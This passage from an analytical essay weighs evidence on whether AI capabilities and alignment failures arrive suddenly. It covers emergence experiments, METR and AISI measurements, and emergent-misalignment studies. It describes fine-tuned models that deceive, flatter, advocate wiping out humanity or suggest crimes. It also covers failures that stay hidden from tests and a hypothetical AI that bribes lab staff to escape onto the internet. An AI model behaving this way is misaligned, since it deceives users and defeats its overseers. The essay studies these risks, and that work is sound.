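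Chance also affects when a skill appears. Two runs with the same design and data can differ in their seed, which determines the random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that didn't. The two groups still appeared when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually as the models grew, although success first became possible quite abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer.

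A laboratory that trains only one model of each size could easily misread such results. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20% at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the third. The skill then has a 20% chance of first appearing in the smallest model, 40% in the middle one and 36% in the largest. Wherever it first appears, the laboratory will see a jump at that size, even though the chance of learning the skill rises across all three sizes.

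These findings don't fully support either side of the argument about emergence. The jumps in individual training runs are real, not just a product of how skills are scored, but they don't always mark the model size at which a skill first becomes possible.

The same researchers tried this with larger models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times and trained each version on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, the versions with half a billion parameters split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Most of the difference came from whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so a sudden rise in a benchmark score can reflect a trivial skill.

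Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in when models learn skills during training. They compared ten runs of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all the models with 160 million parameters or more did, at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

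The probability of the right answer jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Checkpoints were mostly 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the run. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it recovered most of the improvement.

The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready, and the missing attention patterns were holding it back. This is the clearest experimental support for the bottleneck argument. It also shows that the bottleneck can disappear abruptly, without which the argument would not imply a jump. But the tasks were very simple, and each test used a single prompt.

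### Sudden gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may be a better guide to current systems, because developers use it to teach models to reason through long problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to do something it had been unable to do. They wrote puzzles in a new programming language based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters could not solve any of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

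Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers call this grokking, a term from earlier work on arithmetic. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how small networks in those experiments memorised their training examples, kept failing on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly began to get them right.

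Reinforcement learning can produce such jumps partly because a model's chance of completing a multi-step task is found by multiplying its chances of success at each step. In an ordinary test, this multiplication affects only the score, but when a model is rewarded only for the final answer, it also affects how fast the model learns. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified transformer, the strength of the training signal on a task with L steps is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ), where Δ is the probability of the right next step minus that of an unrelated wrong one.

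For a task with ten steps, the signal is strongest when Δ is about 0.91 and about 70 times weaker when Δ is 0.5. A model that is mediocre at each step therefore learns very slowly, then much faster once it is good enough to succeed occasionally. The jump in this case is a real change in how fast the model improves, not an illusion created by the scoring.

Training on tasks of many lengths can help a model learn the harder ones, because success on short tasks improves the skills that slightly longer ones need. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen models to multiply numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that trained only on five-digit numbers made no progress in 1,000 steps. When models trained on a mixture of lengths with small gaps between them, they began to improve rapidly at each length soon after the one before. With large gaps, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits, the models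 went through long plateaus and never learned the hardest length.

So the same method can produce either fairly steady progress or separate jumps, depending on the training problems. A developer with a large supply of graded tasks should see mostly steady progress. Jumps are more likely in abilities with few easy tasks to practise on. Huang and colleagues caution that they varied only the length of the problems, and that hard real-world problems may also need rarer skills or a different kind of planning.

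### From single skills to a whole system

Most of these networks had between a few million and a few billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4. But the difference in size is probably less of a problem than the fact that most of the experiments track one skill at a time, since a sharp left turn would affect many domains.

Suppose there are 1,000 important skills, each with a 20% chance of appearing in a small model, 50% in a medium one and 90% in a large one. If the skills are independent, the three models will have about 200, 500 and 900 of them, and general ability will rise smoothly. If all the skills depend on one component that has the same chances of appearing, each model will have either none of them or all 1,000. Every skill arrives abruptly in both cases, but general ability jumps only in the second.

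Real networks are somewhere in between. Induction heads are a shared component that helps with many kinds of text, and BERT's grammar skills depended on an earlier change. But induction heads formed when the models could still do very little, and most later abilities didn't appear with them. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, training helped models with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations of skills, but helped little with problems that needed a different approach. None of these experiments found a single component that suddenly improved an already capable model in most domains.

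Christiano guessed that deception would develop more smoothly than the abilities in BIG-bench, because it combines many skills and abilities that combine more skills tend to develop more smoothly. This is plausible if strength in some skills can partly make up for weakness in others. But if deception needs all of them, the quiet features suggest it would develop less smoothly, since learning the last skill could make the rest useful at once. Olsson and colleagues also warn that unwanted behaviour could emerge abruptly, so a model's alignment might change suddenly as well as its abilities.

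In a frontier system, even a jump in a single skill could be hard to catch. If a training run lasted 90 days and the model gained a skill within 0.7% of that time, as in the Pythia models, the change would take about 15 hours. A company that tested its model once a week would probably see the model only before and after the change. If it noticed the difference, it could still go back to the last checkpoint before the change and repeat that part of the run, saving checkpoints more often.

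## What the record of AI models in 2025 and 2026 shows

The closest evidence about whole systems, rather than single skills, comes from the models that AI companies trained in 2025 and 2026. Progress clearly sped up over those two years. It is harder to tell whether it sped up smoothly or in a series of steps, partly because companies release only some of their models and partly because the newest ones get nearly full marks on many tests.

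### How long a task a model can finish

METR publishes the best-known measure of this progress, the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then give the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes on half of its attempts. A model with a three-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

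The tasks in METR's original 2025 study ranged from single steps lasting a few seconds to research problems that take experts hours, according to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*. Models at the time almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded on only about 10% of those that take over four hours. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

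It has grown faster since. The table shows METR's estimates as listed in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
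| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last figure is very uncertain, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show its limit. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon was 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 was about 8 months, slightly slower than the old trend. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was about 6 weeks.

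Tests of hacking ability show a similar change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, estimates AI models' time horizon for cybersecurity tasks at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the revised trend.

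### A line, a bend or a step

Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, compared these possibilities in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capabilities. The curves included a straight line, a line with one bend, and separate lines for models that reason at length and models that don't. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the data from the following months.

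A separate trend line for reasoning models gave the best fit on three of the four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On these, reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

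Progress up to April 2026 is therefore best described as a small step followed by a steeper slope. The step isn't certain, since several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well. It also wasn't a jump by the practical definition, because the first reasoning model, o1, had a horizon well above GPT-4's and well below GPT-5's, and people could use it for eight months before GPT-5 came out.

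Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like another step. Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6 had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that came out slightly later, scored only about 1 point above it.

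At the old rate, 5.8 points is five months of progress. Each of the ten largest discontinuities in AI Impacts' survey equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. By this standard, Mythos Preview was a very small discontinuity, though it surprised many people who follow AI.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if the new model marked the start of a lasting trend, time horizons would double every month, and by the end of 2026 AIs would complete tasks that take human experts several years. The essay warned against expecting the doubling time to stay constant. Ordinary research work has changed much less than this projection would suggest. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October the company's agents completed only 35% of its research tasks that take people four to eight hours. Those tasks are messier than METR's, so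 the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Mythos Preview's score also fits a bend in the trend, where progress speeds up without a jump. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Six months at that pace would put a model about 6 points above the old line, almost exactly Mythos Preview's position. This doesn't rule out a step, because Anthropic's line already included models from as late as February 2026, after the faster period had supposedly begun.

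Later models make a lasting bend in the trend more likely than a single step. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the released models alone could support the view that there was one step at Mythos and no other change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account, because their scores kept rising faster than the old trend. In December, Anthropic published charts with three such models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

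This also means insiders and outsiders can see different patterns in the same progress. If Anthropic had released only the November model, its customers would have seen one large rise, while its researchers would have had two intermediate systems to experiment on.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. They saw training compute data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

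The main public evidence is the AECI estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies' models are more closely tuned to benchmarks.

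METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. For now, AIs mainly help human researchers rather than run whole projects themselves.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains. But if the staff were right and research as a whole went twice as fast, about 45% of the original research time must have gone on things that AI didn't speed up at all, such as waiting for experiments. Delays like this could keep the feedback loop from running away.

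Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear right answers, and scores on many of the benchmarks behind it are close to the maximum.

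METR has questioned some of Anthropic's claims about its own pace of progress. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. So even specialists with good access were unsure for months whether the pace had changed enough to matter.

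The assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is substantially speeding up AI research. It is much weaker evidence about whether the intervals between advances will shrink, because one change of pace isn't enough to measure how quickly the remaining problems get harder. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

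### Sudden results in hacking and mathematics

Some measures have moved much more abruptly than the AECI. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which covers Zero Energy, its hardest simulated computer network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

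AISI had designed the network with security experts and had not deliberately planted any way in. But some conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models started without login credentials and had no internet access.

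Both Astra models formed their own theories about the network, tested them, and built tools to do so. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. This suggests that the Astra models worked differently from the models in those tests, as well as making fewer mistakes.

The rise looks less abrupt alongside AISI's previous test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. No publicly released model had finished it before April 2026. AISI found that Mythos Preview then did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model finished in 6 of 10. So for months before GPT-6 Astra, there were models that succeeded in some attempts, though on an easier network.

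The change was even more striking in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the LessWrong user djbinder published in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

Many of the results came out on one day, 6 October, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 maths problems. The company had given them a set of 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. All the solutions came from a single unreleased model, which needed an average of about three hours' worth of computation for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

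The date of a solution also depends on when somebody decides to try, and a model may have been able to solve a problem months before anyone asked it to. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize for each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars on the effort.

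Weaker results came earlier. By February, AI tools had helped with about 100 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At first they mostly found existing solutions, but Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) mentions at least two original proofs. In May, an OpenAI model disproved one of his conjectures, which had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes a steady run of smaller results after that. Mathematicians who followed this work saw the first original proofs about eight months before the October release.

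### Whether one smooth curve could produce both

Other abilities improved steadily over the same period. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with 24 human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. On each of eight open-ended tasks, a model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Models' efficiency with experimental compute had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task.

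At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts three or four months before Opus 5.5, with no break in the curve at that point. But the test covers less than a year of models, and NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) notes that it doesn't measure how well models choose which problem to work on.

A steady rise in one ability can look sudden on a pass-or-fail test, as the ten-step arithmetic showed. The same reasoning can be used to estimate the underlying improvement from pass rates. Suppose a task is a long chain of steps with an equal, independent risk of a fatal mistake at each. If a model's success rate rises from 25% to 50%, its risk per step has halved, because the chance of passing two tasks in a row at 50% each is 25%. In general, the risk per step is proportional to −ln(p), where p is the success rate.

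The next table applies this to OpenAI's research tasks and to the hacking tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Irregular compared the same two models as AISI.

| Test | Comparison | Success rate | Implied fall in risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 1.9-fold |
| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | March to October 2026 | 13% to 35% | 1.9-fold |
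| Irregular, easy challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 14% to 63% | 4.3-fold |
| Irregular, medium challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 15% to 30% | 1.6-fold |
| Irregular, hard challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 17% to 39% | 1.9-fold |
| Irregular, full attack scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 27% to 59% | 2.5-fold |
| AISI's Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 0% to 100% | At least 5.5-fold |

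On the research tasks, the success rate doubled at one length and nearly tripled at the other, but both increases imply the same improvement. A single underlying curve would produce this pattern, though with data from only two dates, we can't tell whether progress between them was smooth.

The figure for Zero Energy assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts. In that case, Sol's true success rate could have been as high as 22%, and GPT-6 Astra's as low as 76%. Even this smallest plausible gap implies a larger improvement than any of Irregular's tests showed. Steadily falling error rates could therefore explain a good part of the AISI result, but probably not all of it.

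The independence assumption is also weakest there, because every run used the same network. If getting through the network depended on one difficult idea, a model that could find the idea would succeed nearly every time and a slightly weaker model never would. A dozen runs on one network are therefore much less informative than one run on each of a dozen networks. Neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest class, so GPT-6 Astra did not master hacking in general.

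In mathematics, the number of problems an AI can solve can grow much faster than its ability. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 problems follows a bell curve. An AI starts three standard deviations below the average problem and gains half a standard deviation every two months. It can solve about 5 problems at the start, then 25, 91, 267 and 635 at two-month intervals. If its developer asked it to try them all for the first time in month six, 267 solutions would appear at once, even though its ability had risen steadily. OpenAI hasn't published which of the 4,000 problems its agents failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can test this explanation properly.

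### More progress from algorithms than from compute

Many forecasts of AI progress start from training compute, which is fairly easy to extrapolate because chips and data centres take years to build. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes such forecasts look less reliable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used.

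Suppose a forecaster expects the next level of ability to need ten times as much compute. If researchers instead make training ten times as efficient, a model can reach that level with the same compute as the last one. A graph of ability against compute would show this progress as a vertical line. If the forecaster instead plotted ability against compute multiplied by efficiency, the new model would be exactly on trend. But that correction helps with prediction only if the forecaster can estimate future efficiency, and companies keep the figures needed for that estimate secret.

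Kaplan's comparison of individual models shows that compute and related measures can miss large differences between models. Pretraining loss is the prediction error after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. It was almost identical for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, yet their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese news site IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o1 but a lower score, 137.

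OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 about seven months apart, but the 15.5 points between them equal more than a year of progress at the rate of Anthropic's models before Mythos. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding of a small step when reasoning models arrived. The change happened because developers added a new kind of training to models of familiar quality, so anyone who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed it.

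McCandlish concludes that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss some very capable models, so Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Algorithms can improve faster than anyone can build data centres, so slow construction protects less against a sudden rise than it once seemed to. Byrnes's scenario, in which a new method needs very little compute, is a more extreme version of the same possibility. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. Gains that come from thousands of experiments tend to arrive gradually.

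### Why so many forecasts were too low

In the October 2026 article that reviewed his four drivers of progress, Todd also checked the accuracy of 18 months of AI forecasts. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. Professional forecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

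A large forecasting error doesn't show that progress jumped, because forecasters can also be badly wrong about smooth growth. Someone who expects an ability to double every seven months will predict about a 6-fold rise over 18 months. If it doubles every four months instead, the real rise is nearly 23-fold, and the forecast is too low by a factor of almost four.

A total can grow at an increasing rate even when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the overall growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, so it would have increased even if each company's own rate had stayed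 the same.

Repeated errors in the same direction show that forecasters had the wrong rate and were slow to correct it, but not that intermediate systems were missing. A better test for jumps is whether forecasts from one model to the next suddenly miss by a large amount after a period of doing well. Mythos Preview, which was ahead by about five months, is the clearest recent candidate.

### Which abilities rose together

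In one group of domains, recent progress fits claim 1a, that all domains generalise together. Progress on general benchmarks, software tasks and mathematics sped up when reasoning models arrived, and AISI dates the faster trend in hacking to the same period, late 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also thinks hacking skill increasingly comes from general gains in programming and autonomy rather than special training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, after one from Anthropic, so the skill is unlikely to come from a technique unique to Anthropic.

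But a computer can check the results in all of these domains, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train for them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. If so, the shared rise is weaker evidence for a general leap than it appears, because this training method, rather than a core of intelligence, could have produced it in these domains while improving many others less.

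Abilities within AI research are also very uneven. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. The last figure is low even though programming is supposed to be a strength. Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

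The same article lists planning experiments among the things AI still does poorly, although Opus 5.5 beat human experts at choosing them in *TasteVal*. The findings probably differ because *TasteVal* gave the model a defined problem and a coding agent to run its experiments, while an OpenAI researcher has to decide what is worth studying and notice when apparently finished work is wrong. Models may well have passed experts at the first kind of planning in mid-2026 and still be some way behind at the second. If so, two parts of what people usually call a single skill would reach human level at different times.

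## Whether alignment would fail once or at every step

Even a sudden rise in capability is a sharp left turn only if alignment fails at the same time, which it might not. Alignment could survive several steps and fail at the last one, or it could fail early, while AI systems are still too weak to do much harm.

### When the first failure comes

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn compared three levels of AI ability: where alignment first fails, where AI becomes dangerous, and where AI does alignment research better than people. He argued that their order matters a great deal.

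If alignment fails well before AI is dangerous, researchers can watch models that seemed aligned go wrong, find out why and try again. If alignment lasts until AI is a superhuman researcher, aligned AIs can do much of the work before anyone needs a permanent solution. Jermyn thought a first failure near human level would be worst, because people would have no harmless failures to study and no powerful AIs to help with the research.

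Jermyn didn't think the order was fixed. Developers could, for example, put weak models in situations that encourage misbehaviour, so that failures show up sooner. A reader suggested testing human-level AIs inside simulated worlds, but Jermyn doubted that this would contain them. He expected developers to train such systems on huge amounts of text, which could teach them how people and computers work. He thought such a system might then persuade or bribe somebody in the lab to connect it to the internet. The reader replied that this was a good reason not to give an untested system all that knowledge.

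Byrnes doubts that the most favourable order is possible. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive. He thinks a tenfold gain would need AIs that can already make discoveries without supervision, and those are the ones he considers dangerous. Anthropic staff reported an estimated 12-fold gain, which is evidence against his view if it is roughly right. But that estimate is for AI development in general, and progress in alignment is harder to check.

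Jermyn's analysis covers only the first failure. If AI goes through several steps, alignment could fail more than once, and studying the first failure helps only if later ones resemble it.

### Three patterns of failure

In a *late failure*, alignment holds through the early steps and breaks at the last. This can happen without any deception by the system, if its goal matches the intended one in every situation it has met so far and the last step gives it options it never had before. This is roughly what Soares expects.

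In *repeated failure*, alignment breaks visibly at each step and developers repair it before the next. This requires that systems can't or don't hide what has gone wrong, that the failures are small enough to survive, and that the repairs change what the system is trying to do rather than teach it to pass a test. Even repairs that usually work may not be enough over a long series. If each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row work is 59%.

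A *hidden failure* happens early but goes unnoticed. If the system hides the failure deliberately, this pattern requires more of the system than the others do. The system must know that people are training and testing it, want something beyond its current task, and behave well so consistently that training doesn't remove the unwanted goal. If each step is a new model, the goal must also arise again in each one or pass from one to the next, perhaps through training data that the older model wrote. But a failure can also stay hidden without the system hiding it, if nobody tests the situation in which it appears.

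A late alignment failure and a hidden one look the same from outside, because in both cases a long record of good behaviour ends in disaster. If the failure is hidden, though, the earlier systems already contain a flaw that could be found.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The most direct experiments on abrupt changes of character concern emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated wiping out humanity.

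The model didn't give misaligned answers most of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions Betley's team picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions the team fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that insecure code isn't the only training data that can make a model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set of examples had this effect. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The reward was only a score and didn't show the model what malicious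 behaviour looks like, so the model probably drew on something it had already learned.

The researchers looked for this inside GPT-4o and found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important resembled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues got similar results with four other models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening single features raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62%.

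If one feature can cause so many kinds of misbehaviour, we might expect them to appear together. To test this, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples each and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. The table gives average results for five of the models. Each number is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50% to 75% of answers counts as 0.5.

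| Model | Deception | False statements | Dangerous content | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ministral got worse on every measure, while Gemma-4 became much more deceptive and otherwise hardly changed. Before the fine-tuning, 46% to 70% of answers to the relevant prompts were already deceptive. The researchers also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.2. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found both changes in only five of the 15 cases in which a model became misaligned or less truthful.

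So the different misbehaviours seem to share causes but not to appear together. A test for one can easily miss the others, and alignment could fail in several steps even if capabilities rose in a single step.

### How suddenly the change comes

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues made the best-known case that emergent misalignment appears abruptly. They built "model organisms", small and simple examples of the problem that are easy to study. In the simplest one, they trained only a tiny add-on that could change one part of the network in a single direction. They reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned state.

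Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and risky financial advice. They then trained the model on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. The misaligned answers appeared quickly. The add-on also changed direction suddenly at around step 200, but this didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and it didn't recur when the researchers misaligned the model again. A sudden internal change is therefore not yet a reliable sign of this kind of failure.

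A related experiment by Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the change into phases. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after the model's style and persona had changed.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results also suggest that learning the task and losing alignment can be separate events. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, saved checkpoints, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Seven runs ended in misalignment. At the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, these models had learned 93% of the task on average. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment held until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply, though the model had little left to learn by then.

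This looks like a small-scale example of a late failure, but the order depends on the task. When the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, on average less than 40% of the way through training. Giving dangerous advice to patients is already close to the behaviour the test measures, so there was less of a gap between learning the task and failing the test.

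Other evidence points to gradual change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose steadily as a model's error on the training examples fell. Misalignment could still rise suddenly in time, because the error sometimes drops within a few training steps. They also found that the same kind of training could leave a model nearly harmless on one question and clearly misaligned on another.

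Repair can be quick too, but it is less dependable than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao and colleagues at first needed only 40, and the repaired model then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

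*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that blocks some of the internal features behind the misbehaviour. It worked for one pass through the training data, but the misbehaviour returned with further training. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which repaired models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training. The failure had become hidden, though the models did not intend to deceive.

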